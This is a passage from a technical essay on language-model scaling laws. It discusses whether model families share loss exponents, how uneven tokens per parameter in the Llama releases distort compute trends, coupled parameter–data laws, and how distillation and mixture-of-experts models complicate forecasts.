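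*Ticket-Bench* (2025), a multilingual test of models acting as agents, finds that accuracy rises most steeply with size in the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen2.5 and xLAM-2 improve more slowly and level off at a lower accuracy. This is weaker evidence because it compares raw accuracy against parameter count. If a family's larger models also received more training, the family will look steeper on such a plot, whatever its return to compute.

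One shared slope can still predict well. In a test by Cai and colleagues, a simple baseline with one slope on compute and an intercept for each family predicted slightly better than their model of latent skills. Neither model allowed slopes to vary between families, so the test doesn't show how much separate slopes would have helped.

### The case for universal exponents

There is also a theoretical argument that the exponents should agree. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that current language models belong to a universality class, a term from physics for systems that differ in detail but follow power laws with the same exponents. Data and architecture would then change the coefficients, which set the level of the curve, but not the exponents.

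They trace the loss to three separate causes. Training is incomplete, and the loss from this falls as the cube root of training time, because the softmax function (which turns a model's outputs into probabilities) gives ever weaker learning signals as the predictions become more confident. A model of width m has to fit more concepts into its internal vectors than they have dimensions, and the resulting interference falls as 1/m. Its ℓ layers each make similar small corrections, whose errors average out as 1/ℓ. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, the loss is

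L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where L₀ is the irreducible loss. The parameter count is roughly 12m²ℓ. For a fixed N, the loss is lowest when the ratio of width to depth is c_m/(2c_ℓ), which does not depend on N. Width and depth should then both grow as the cube root of N, so their two penalties merge into one:

L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_N/N^(1/3)

This is the Chinchilla law with α = β = 1/3. Minimising the loss for a fixed C = 6ND makes N and D each grow as the square root of C, so excess loss falls as C^(−1/6). Ten times the compute divides excess loss by about 1.47. All compute-optimal families would have parallel lines on logarithmic axes, as a shared slope requires.

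Liu and Gore test the theory on Pythia, on losses that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the Chinchilla experiments, and on Farseer, a set of models that Li and colleagues trained to study scaling. Their main fits fix the exponents at the theoretical values. A good fit is only weak evidence for those values, because a change in E can offset a change in α. Their additional fits, which let the exponents vary, are more informative.

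| | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for time or data when free (theory: 0.333) | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Exponent for size when free | not reported | width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20 (theory: 1) | 0.30 ± 0.01 (theory: 0.333) |
| c_D | 2,178 ± 421 | 1,084 ± 11 | 918 ± 6 |
| c_N | 555 ± 46 | 327 ± 4 | 331 ± 3 |
| Best tokens per parameter | 60 ± 38 | 36 ± 2 | 21 ± 0.5 |

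The exponents for data agree well across three independently built families, but the exponents for size agree less well. Farseer's size exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3, which would leave the size penalty 17% higher than the theory predicts after a hundredfold increase in N. Liu and Gore fairly describe the values as broadly consistent, though the agreement is weaker by the standard of a statistical test. Pythia's range of widths and depths is too narrow to tell us much.

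The result also depends on which models are included. The theory concerns large, well-trained models, and Liu and Gore drop 10 of the 245 Chinchilla points, 80 of the 404 Farseer points and, for width and depth, the two smallest Pythia models. They choose the Chinchilla and Farseer cut-offs by minimising the uncertainty of the fitted coefficients. All three are research suites with consistent recipes, which makes them much closer to strict families than Llama or Qwen releases.

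### Exponents that come from the data

The more common view, as Liu and Gore acknowledge, is that a power law in loss reflects a power law in the data. Some facts and patterns occur constantly in text, while a long tail of others are rare. If models learn the common ones first, the remaining loss comes from the rare ones they haven't learned yet.

A short calculation in Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, gives the resulting exponent. Rank the patterns by importance, and let the jth contribute j^(−b) to the loss, with b greater than 1. After a model has learned the first k, the remaining loss is proportional to k^(−(b − 1)). If k grows with resources R as R^ρ, then

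remaining loss ∝ R^(−ρ(b − 1))

b describes the data, and ρ describes how quickly the learner works through it. Two families share an exponent if they agree on both, or if their differences in b and ρ cancel. Wang also shows that the order of learning matters, because a model may miss an important pattern early and still learn many less important ones. If ρ tracks only the unbroken run of top-ranked patterns learned so far, the exponent can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.40 when b = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25. This is a stylised model, and nobody has yet measured b and ρ for a language model and used them to predict its exponent.

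The two views may each be right about a different stage of training. Liu and Gore cite a calculation from the statistics of language that puts the exponent for data between 0.14 and 0.19, which matches early training. Later training follows a steeper law, with an exponent near 1/3. They suggest that data determines the exponent while the model's predictions are still vague, and that the softmax mechanism determines it once the predictions become confident. If so, families of small or briefly trained models could have different exponents and still converge on the same one later.

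The best evidence that data can change a slope comes from Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained 255 models with between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, using the same architecture and tuning rules on three different collections of text, 85 models for each. They then compared errors on two test distributions as compute F grew:

error on one / error on the other = γF^Δβ

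Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If it is zero, the ratio stays constant as compute increases. Otherwise, the gap narrows or widens.

On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the gaps between subjects narrowed. Models trained on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, began with humanities 29% behind science and mathematics and ended within 5%. Models trained on DCLM, a filtered web collection, began 21% behind and ended 12% behind. The two families therefore cannot have had the same slope in both groups of subjects. They had the same test, architecture and budgets, and differed only in their training text. However, the equation has no irreducible loss, so a subject close to its floor will seem to improve slowly.

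Regional varieties of English had different slopes. Relative to American English, the gap for Canadian English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5% for each tenfold increase in compute, while the gap for Nigerian English widened by 0.3 to 0.8%. Varieties with more English speakers online had better relative slopes, with a correlation of at least 0.82 across ten varieties. Adding parameters changed the gaps, but adding tokens to a model of fixed size kept the lines parallel.

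These differences are modest, but they show that a family's slope depends on the test. If two developers' data mixtures differ in law or Nigerian English, their model families may have parallel lines on a broad average of tests but diverging lines on a legal exam.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Controlled experiments avoid most of the uncertainty about recipes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before 2017. They also built an older style of Transformer by reverting four later changes: the activation function, normalisation, the encoding of word position and the learning-rate schedule. They trained all three on the same data with the same tokenizer, and tuned learning rates separately for each.

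After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted excess loss to a power of compute. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. To see what these gaps mean, consider how much less compute the faster-improving family needs to match the slower one. If their exponents are α₁ and α₂, with α₁ the larger, this multiplier grows with the slower family's compute as

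C^(1 − α₂/α₁)

The LSTM's multiplier nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured it directly as 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower level. The older Transformer's multiplier grows by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute.

The models were tiny, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and at most 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The confidence intervals on the exponents are at most ±0.001, but they cover only the error in fitting the line. Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the choice of irreducible loss and the data to matter more, and they note that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers. The difference between LSTMs and Transformers is large enough to remain despite a good deal of error from these sources, but the exact exponents may change.

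Their Transformer exponent of 0.093 is also far below the 1/6 that Liu and Gore predict. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, which describes only large and well-trained models. Every model in this experiment is smaller than the smallest ones that Liu and Gore excluded from part of their Pythia analysis. But the two results are compatible only if exponents change with scale, and in that case a slope estimated from very small models should not be used for large ones.

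*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) tested at larger scale whether changes to a standard Transformer alter the exponent or only the constant, using ladders of models trained with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. One change, a boundary operator, rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier representation of the input. In another, model growth, the model starts shallow and gains layers partway through training. In a third, recursion, the model applies the same layers more than once instead of having separate copies.

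| Comparison | Compute multiplier over the range tested | Growth per tenfold compute | Implied gap in exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM and modern Transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | 7.9 to 29 | about 90% | 28% |
| Older and modern Transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | not given | about 10% | 4% |
| Standard Transformer and one with the operator (Chen and colleagues) | 1.12 to 1.25 | 6% | 2% |
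| Standard Transformer and one with the operator and growth (Chen and colleagues) | 1.30 to 1.55 | 9% | 4% |
| Standard Transformer and a deeper one (Chen and colleagues) | 1.08 throughout | none | none |

The last two columns, calculated from the reported multipliers or exponents, show that the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gundlach and colleagues describe their older and modern Transformers as having nearly the same scaling, while Chen and colleagues describe growth as improving the exponent, contrary to conventional wisdom. Yet the slopes differ by about 4% in both cases. Whether the lines count as parallel depends on how far one extends them. Chen and colleagues, for example, project that the advantage of a growing model will rise from 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP to 2.7 at 10^25.

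Recursion by itself did not change the exponent. Models that reused their layers trailed models with separate layers by a roughly constant factor, and both improved as they grew.

Chen and colleagues checked the trend by training a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast, which is good evidence that the growing family's line continues. They did not train a standard Transformer at the same compute, so their multiplier of 1.8 at that point still relies on extrapolating the standard Transformer's line.

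They also found that the exponent advantage of the model with the boundary operator disappeared when they trained it with settings chosen for the standard model. A developer who tunes small models more carefully than large ones will get a shallower slope from the same architecture. Differences in tuning may explain some of the variation in slope among released families.

Optimisers seem to matter less for language models than one theoretical result suggests. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) studied random-feature regression, a simplified network whose first layer stays random while only the output weights learn. Under conditions meant to resemble natural language, the exponent for model size was 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with the full natural gradient, a method that corrects for the different strengths of patterns in the data.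 Stand-ins for two optimisers used in practice, AdamW and the newer Muon, gave exponents of 0.16 and 0.31 respectively.

The exponents differ by far more than the uncertainty in the better-measured ones, but gradient descent ran for the same 2,000 steps at every model size. Only the output weights are learned, so the task is a linear regression, and with enough steps gradient descent would normally approach the answer that the natural gradient computes directly. The gap therefore reflects what each method achieves in a fixed number of steps, whereas a developer would train a larger model for more steps.

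Results from real language models point the other way. Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same slope with AdamW as with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum, though the latter was less stable. An improved exponent would make Muon's speed-up over AdamW grow with model size, but Ramani and Jain themselves cite a study in which it fell from about 1.4 at smaller sizes to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters.

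### Which families can share a slope

Dense Transformers trained from scratch in one pass over broad web text can reasonably share a loss exponent if their developers scale them similarly and tune them at each size. They can use different optimisers and different versions of the usual components, because such changes move the exponent by about 4% at most in the experiments. A forecaster who prefers partial pooling could set τ to a few per cent of the average slope, which is more realistic than zero and would still let a family with three models take its slope almost entirely from the other families.

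LSTMs and Transformers should not share a slope. Families that train repeatedly on the same text need at least their own β. Growing models are close enough to ordinary Transformers to share their slope in a forecast one or two orders of magnitude ahead, but not five.

It is unclear whether mixture-of-experts models have the same slope as dense models, and the question matters now that so many developers release them. Gundlach and colleagues treat their advantage over dense models as a constant factor of two, taken from other studies. Liu and Gore also expect only the coefficients to change, but Chen and colleagues cite a prediction that the advantage grows with compute. Until someone settles this, dense and mixture-of-experts families should have separate average slopes, or a τ large enough to allow for any difference.

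The case for sharing a slope is weaker for benchmark scores, which most forecasters of released models use. None of these studies tests whether released families have equal slopes in log-odds against compute. Held and colleagues' results suggest that slopes will be most similar on broad tests that every developer's data covers, and least similar on specialised ones. The fourfold range in the probe study fits that pattern, though that study uses an unusual measure. For a specialised benchmark, a forecaster should estimate τ from the available families and expect it to be large.

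## Do the sizes of one family lie on a single compute trend?

A compute trend line fitted to the sizes of one family can predict the next size poorly, even if the developer trains every size with the same recipe, so that one Chinchilla law describes them all exactly. Compute is a product of parameters and tokens, and developers rarely increase the two in the same proportion.

### Tokens per parameter in the Llama releases

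The first three generations of Llama show how uneven the growth is. (Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 changed the training method or the architecture as well.)

| Model | N | D | D/N | C ≈ 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10^22 |
| | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10^22 |
| | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
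| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 286 | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| | 13 billion | 2.0 trillion | 154 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| | 34 billion (not released) | 2.0 trillion | 59 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The Llama 1 figures come from Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, and the Llama 2 figures come from the paper on that release. For the two smaller Llama 3.1 models, NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's model card, gives only "15T+" training tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, also from Meta, gives Llama 2's training data as 1.8 trillion tokens, slightly less than the Llama 2 paper does. Using that figure would lower the compute estimate for every Llama 2 model by 10%, shifting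 the family left on a plot against compute without changing its slope.

Within Llama 2, larger models use more compute only because they have more parameters. The same is almost true of Llama 3.1, where tokens per parameter fall by a factor of nearly 50 from the smallest model to the largest.

Meta had good reason to train its smaller models on more tokens per parameter. A small model takes less compute to run, so it can be worth training far past the point where the same training compute would have produced a better larger model. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues aimed for the best performance at each level of inference compute. They found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended 200 billion for a 10-billion-parameter model. Keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters constant would also have been impractical,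 because at the 8B's ratio of 1,875, Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 760 trillion tokens.

The practice of training every size on the same text predates Llama. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The ratio therefore falls from 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest model to 1.7 for the largest.

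### Three points from one loss surface

To see what this does to a trend, take the Chinchilla law as Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it, with their constants to four decimal places where they matter:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This is an illustrative surface and not an estimate of Llama's actual loss. The experiments behind it used at most 500 billion tokens, so 15 trillion is already a thirtyfold extrapolation, and Meta's data and tokenizer were different. What the surface offers is a world in which everyone knows the right answer. Put three models on it with the sizes of Llama 3.1 and exactly 15 trillion tokens each:

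| Model | Size penalty | Data penalty | Excess loss | Lowest possible excess loss at the same compute | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.173 | 0.032 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 36% |
| 70B | 0.081 | 0.032 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 10% |
| 405B | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.076 | 0.075 | 1% |

A straight line fitted to the logarithm of excess loss against the logarithm of compute gives an exponent of 0.254, with an R² of 0.997. No model's loss is more than 0.004 from the line, far less than the variation Choshen and colleagues report from retraining a model with a different random start.

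The exponent that a developer could sustain is lower. With a fixed budget, loss is at its minimum when a 1% increase in N and a 1% increase in D would lower it equally, which means

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

To preserve this balance as compute grows, N^α and D^β must grow at the same rate. Since ND is proportional to C, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties, and therefore excess loss, fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is C^(−0.178) with these constants.

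The family's line is steeper because its small models are further from the best use of their compute. Dividing compute optimally between parameters and training tokens could match the 8B's loss with less than a fifth of its FLOP, while the 405B is already almost optimal. Larger models in the family therefore improve both because they get more compute and because they use it better, but only the gains from more compute can continue. The fitted line crosses the curve of lowest possible loss at about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, just short of the 405B, and beyond that point it predicts losses lower than any division of compute could achieve.

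At 10^27 FLOP the difference is substantial:

| Forecast at 10^27 FLOP | Excess loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the family's line | 0.032 | 1.849 |
| Best allocation (3.3 trillion parameters, 50 trillion tokens) | 0.042 | 1.859 |
| Keeping D at 15 trillion (11 trillion parameters) | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Reaching the loss that the line forecasts would take about 4.2 times the compute, even with the best allocation. The gap in loss is only 0.009, or half a per cent, but near the loss floor a small percentage difference in loss can correspond to a large multiple of compute. A law reported to predict loss to within 1% can therefore still be far off in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

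The example depends on its constants, and their statistical uncertainty is large at 10^27 FLOP. With the original estimates of Hoffmann and colleagues (E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849), the exponent fitted to the three models is 0.19, compared with 0.155 for the best allocation. The line's forecast at 10^27 FLOP is then off by a factor of 2.3 in compute, which is a smaller error than with the example's constants but in the same direction.

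It can go the other way. When D is fixed, the slope at any point on the family's curve is

α × (size penalty / excess loss)

The curve is steep for an overtrained small model, because size accounts for most of its excess loss, and flatter for a large model trained on too little text, because data accounts for most of the excess and adding parameters helps less. In the example, the slope falls from 0.29 at the 8B model to 0.20 at the 405B, and it would be 0.11 for an 11-trillion-parameter model trained on the same tokens. With GPT-3's sizes and token count, the same surface gives a slope of 0.14 between the 13-billion and 175-billion models, below the optimum of 0.178. A forecaster who extended that line would underestimate how well a better-balanced run could do.

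This also affects pooling between families. On this one surface, lines through Llama 1, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have exponents of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25. Someone testing whether the generations share a slope in compute might conclude that Meta's recipe scaled better with each generation, although all three follow the same law here, with identical constants. This effect probably accounts for part of the spread in slopes among released models. Partial pooling would treat it as a random difference between families, although it follows predictably from how much text each size was trained on.

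### What a free floor absorbs

The line in the example had the advantage of knowing E. A forecaster with nothing but the three losses would more likely fit a curve with its own floor:

L = F + G/C^s

Three points determine the three unknowns exactly, giving F = 1.849 and s = 0.348. The exponent is now α because only N changes. Whenever D is fixed, the fit treats the data penalty, here 0.032, as if it were irreducible.

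At 10^27 FLOP the curve predicts a loss of 1.863, which is correct for the 11-trillion-parameter model in the table. The curve is too pessimistic for a developer who also finds or generates more text, and the error grows with compute. With the best allocation, loss would fall below the supposed floor at about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

So the same noise-free points can produce a forecast that is too optimistic or one that is too pessimistic, depending on a choice about the floor that many forecasters will hardly notice making. Better curve fitting does not help, because all three models were trained on the same amount of data, and we can't learn from them what more data would do.

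### Fitting parameters and tokens separately

The natural remedy is to give N and D separate terms, as the Chinchilla law does, but the losses from a released family often cannot determine all the parameters. If D is the same for every size, they determine only the sum of E and the data penalty. In the example, setting E to 1.70 and the data penalty to 0.149 fits the three models exactly as well as the true values do. With β unchanged, however, these incorrect values predict that going from 15 to 50 trillion tokens would lower loss by 0.053, while the true values predict a reduction of 0.011.

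Llama 1 has two values of D, but this barely helps separate the effects of size and data. The two larger models are also the ones trained on more tokens, and on the illustrative surface the extra 0.4 trillion tokens lower the loss by only 0.010. Comparing generations gives a wider range of D, since Llama 2 7B was trained on twice as much text as its Llama 1 counterpart. But Touvron and colleagues also changed the data mix and doubled the context length (how much text the model reads at once), and a fit would attribute the effects of those changes to the extra tokens.

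The losses recorded during a training run also show how loss varies with D. Touvron and colleagues saw no sign of saturation in any size of Llama 2 after 2 trillion tokens, so the data term was evidently still falling. But an estimate of β from such curves can include some of the effect of the learning-rate schedule, because a model halfway through a run usually has a higher loss than one whose schedule ended at that point.

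A developer can find the compute-optimal trend by experiment. For Llama 3, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, with several sizes at each of a series of compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. Loss plotted against size was U-shaped at every budget, because a model can be too small to have enough capacity or too large to be trained on enough text. Meta fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the compute-optimal model, and extrapolated the trend in those points. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the predicted optimum was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, which is close to what Meta built.

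The surface fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues puts the optimum for the same budget at about 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The disagreement makes little difference to loss, because the curves are flat near the bottom, and Meta found that they become flatter as budgets grow. This flatness helps anyone choosing a model size, but not a forecaster working from the released models, because the smallest of them is far from the bottom of its curve.

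### Parallel lines at a fixed ratio

Overtrained models can still follow a compute trend. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of web text with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. On a logarithmic plot of excess loss against compute, the models at each ratio from 20 upward formed a straight line. More overtraining raised the line but barely changed its slope.

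The Chinchilla law implies this if α and β are equal, since its two penalties then merge at any constant ratio. In terms of C and M, the law becomes

L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η))C^(−η)

where η is α/2, and a and b are A and B multiplied by 6^η. M appears only in the bracket, which sets the height of the line. With the slightly unequal exponents of Besiroglu and colleagues, the slope at any fixed ratio still lies between 0.174 and 0.183, close to the 0.178 of the best allocation. Had Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models at 1,875 tokens per parameter, the line through them would have sat too high but pointed in very nearly the right direction. The released family is misleading because each size lies on a different one of these parallel lines, and a fit that joins them up cuts across from the high lines to the low ones.

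Gadre and colleagues also show that adding one small model at a different ratio can fix this. They fitted the four unknowns to only five small models. Four were trained at 20 tokens per parameter and could not have separated a from b on their own. The fifth was their smallest model, trained at 320 tokens per parameter. The fitted law predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model at 640 tokens per parameter to within 0.7%, although training that model took 300 times the compute of all five together. The error was also 0.7% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter.

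At 5 tokens per parameter the models did not follow the trend, so the parallel lines may not extend to badly undertrained models. Gadre and colleagues also tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter and reused them at the other ratios, which happened to work well here but may not elsewhere.

The same correction carries over to average benchmark scores. Across all the ratios, Gadre and colleagues found that the average error on 17 tasks depended on loss:

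error = ε − k exp(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants to be fitted. Chaining this to the law for loss, they predicted the 6.9-billion model's average error to within 0.05% of its value, and the heavily overtrained model's to within 3.6%. This needed more expensive data than predicting loss did. Without a 1.4-billion-parameter model in the second fit, the error of 0.05% became 10.6%. Individual tasks were much less predictable, and on HellaSwag the forecasts missed by between 26% and 82%, depending on the training text. A forecaster who replaces compute with N and D should therefore expect the benefit to show up in averages first.

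### When parameters and tokens interact

Even the two-term law rests on a questionable assumption. Its data term contains no N, so the law predicts that adding a trillion tokens lowers loss by the same amount for an 8-billion-parameter model as for a 405-billion-parameter one. Two recent laws drop this assumption.

Li and colleagues, whose Farseer suite contains about 1,000 models, fit a nine-parameter law in which both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term vary with N. The fitted exponent on D falls from about 0.46 at 100 million model parameters to about 0.21 at 6.4 billion. On models outside the range of the fit, their law's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla law. On the largest of these models, with 25.1 billion parameters, their law's error was 0.47%.

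*Skaling* gets an interaction from a single extra parameter, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law. A smaller k means that adding parameters and tokens together lowers loss by more than the sum of the reductions from adding each alone. *Skaling* also finds evidence for an interaction without relying on this formula. It estimates the slopes of the loss surface directly from neighbouring runs in the Farseer suite, and finds that the effect of one quantity changes with the other across the whole grid. This could not happen under any law that adds separate terms for N and D.

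The paper compares all three laws on the Farseer suite and on SK-Grid, a new set of 134 models. The figures are average percentage errors on held-out runs:

| Held-out runs | Chinchilla | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer suite, larger models | 1.48 | 2.37 | 0.47 |
| Farseer suite, more tokens | 1.98 | 4.13 | 0.88 |
| Farseer suite, both | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| SK-Grid, larger models | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
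| SK-Grid, more tokens | 1.44 | 4.45 | 0.58 |
| SK-Grid, both | 5.17 | 3.98 | 0.70 |

Skaling does best throughout, though the three laws are practically tied on the hardest test in the Farseer suite, and the hardest test on SK-Grid has only three runs. Farseer does much worse here than in the paper that introduced it. *Skaling* reports that several optimisers, including Li and colleagues' own procedure, did not improve the fit by much. A law with nine parameters may be a poor choice for a forecaster with a dozen models, even if its inventors can fit it accurately.

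Exponents are not interchangeable between these laws. On SK-Grid, the Chinchilla fit has a floor of 1.75, and its constants imply a compute-optimal exponent of 0.16. The Skaling fit to the same losses has a floor of 1.14 and an exponent of 0.10. The runs are too small to determine how much of the loss is floor. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k is much closer to 1 and the extra parameter brings little improvement.

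The laws also disagree about which compute trend a developer should follow. Li and colleagues find that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, and point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 have high ratios. *Skaling* uses the same suite but finds that the best ratio falls, and its direct estimates of the surface support this. On SK-Grid, however, its fit has the ratio rising. The high ratios of the smaller released models are weak evidence that the best ratio rises, because their developers overtrained them to save on running costs. Llama 3.1 405B is stronger evidence, because Meta was aiming for the optimum and the model has 39 tokens per parameter.

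A fixed ratio remains a sound basis for forecasting from compute alone. In a separate test, *Skaling* fitted an ordinary power law to the low-compute Farseer runs at each ratio and predicted the high-compute runs at the same ratio with an average error of 0.99%. The error was 2.34% for a single Chinchilla law covering all ratios and 0.60% for Skaling's law.

Anyone who can train a few small models can also supply the variation in D that a released family lacks. *Skaling* recommends an L-shaped set of experiments, with one arm that varies N on a small amount of text and another that varies D for small models. This takes five to ten times less compute than the full grids, and on SK-Grid the coupled law predicted the largest runs to within 1.15%. The Chinchilla law, fitted to the same L, missed them by 14.6%, so the saving depends on using the right formula. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 resemble the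 arm that varies N, though they took far more compute to train, and they lack the arm that varies D.

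## Which differences in training take a model off its family's trend?

Separate terms for parameters and tokens correct for how long each size trained. They cannot correct for a developer who made one size differently from another, and a shared name often hides such differences. How much this matters depends on which sizes got the different treatment. Suppose a change in the recipe lifts model i by δ_i logits above where the common recipe would have put it. The fitted slope then moves by

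Σ(x_i − x̄)δ_i / Sxx

where x is log₁₀ C and Sxx is its spread within the family, as before. When every size gets the same lift, the terms cancel and only the intercept changes. A lift that goes only to the small models flattens the line, and one that goes only to the large models steepens it. A mistake in C works the same way. If a model's true compute is ten times the recorded figure, its point sits one unit too far left, which on a line with slope b looks like a lift of b logits.

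### Small models made from larger ones

Meta made the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models in *Llama 3.2* (2024) by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, cutting out parts of the network in a single pass and adjusting the weights that remained. It then recovered some of the lost performance by distillation, in which a small model (the student) is trained to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Ordinary pretraining uses only the token that came next, but these students were also trained on the scores that the 8B and 70B models gave to the possible next tokens, which provide much more information from the same text.

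NVIDIA's copy of the model card lists up to 9 trillion training tokens, so 6ND is about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the 1B model and 1.6 × 10^23 for the 3B. These figures leave out the compute used to run and train the teachers. The compute for running them is fairly small, since the card lists 86,000 GPU-hours for producing their outputs and 830,000 for training the two students. Training the teachers took much more. The 8B model alone took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, 13 times the figure for the 1B, and part of the result carried over directly into the 1B's weights.

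It isn't obvious how much of the teachers' training compute to count toward the student. Meta would have trained the teachers anyway, and one teacher can serve many students, so the small models took Meta little additional compute. But the forecaster wants to predict a model at the top of the size range, which may have no larger model to learn from.

Suppose that without help from the teachers, the five Llama 3 models from 1B to 405B would all lie on a line with a slope of 0.8 logits per tenfold increase in compute. Suppose also that this help is worth a threefold increase in compute (an invented figure) to the two smallest. It then raises them by 0.38 logits, and the fitted slope drops to 0.65. The fit still looks good, with an R² of 0.98, but its forecast at 10^27 FLOP is 0.3 logits too low, as if the future model had less than half its actual compute.

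Meta built the two largest Llama 3.2 models, 11B and 90B, by adding image-reading components to existing Llama 3.1 text models. It left the language weights unchanged to preserve text performance. Text benchmarks don't use the added parameters, so plotting these models as new sizes counts the same evidence twice, the second time with too large an N. Meta also includes Llama-Minitron 3.1 4B in the Llama 3.1 family, although another company, NVIDIA, pruned and distilled it from the 8B model.

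Alibaba's Qwen team distils later, during post-training, which turns a pretrained base model into a usable assistant. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the smaller Qwen3 models learned from the larger ones at this stage. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which reuses the method for models that also read images, describes two phases. The student first trains on answers that teachers wrote. It then writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's.

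The Qwen team found that small models performed better and trained more efficiently when they learned from a teacher model (distillation) than when they learned by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning). *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a plausible reason: the teacher guides a small model toward solutions it might never find by exploring on its own. The survey adds that a student benefits only from what it can absorb, so the smallest model in a family won't necessarily gain the most.

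For Qwen3, a forecaster can avoid the effect of distillation by fitting the trend to base-model scores, because all the base models went through the same three stages of pretraining on about 36 trillion tokens and distillation came later. This doesn't work for Llama 3.2, because Meta used teacher models during pretraining. In Gemma 2, Google distilled the 2B and 9B models but trained the 27B from scratch, which should make the family's scores rise less steeply with size. In Gemma 3, it distilled every size.

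Developers usually disclose in the model card or technical report when a small model was made with help from another model, using terms such as "teacher", "distilled", "pruned" or "initialised from". They rarely provide the same small model trained without that help, so the size of the improvement is usually unknown.

### Which parameters count in a mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only one or a few of them. Such a model has a total parameter count, which includes every parameter the computer has to store, and an active count, which includes only the parameters used on any given token. The FLOP formula uses the active count, but performance depends on both, so it is hard to predict from a trend in compute alone.

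Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced two models of this kind, Scout and Maverick, along with a much larger one, Behemoth, that was still training. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a copy of the model card, lists about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout, and *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* lists 22 trillion for Maverick. The table's figure for Behemoth, 30 trillion, is an assumption based on Meta's description of the overall training mixture as larger than that. The scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, come from the Qwen team's own tests of both base models.

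| | Scout | Maverick | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion | 288 billion |
| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion | nearly 2 trillion |
| Experts | 16 | 128 | 16 |
| 6ND with active parameters (FLOP) | 4.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| 6ND with total parameters (FLOP) | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
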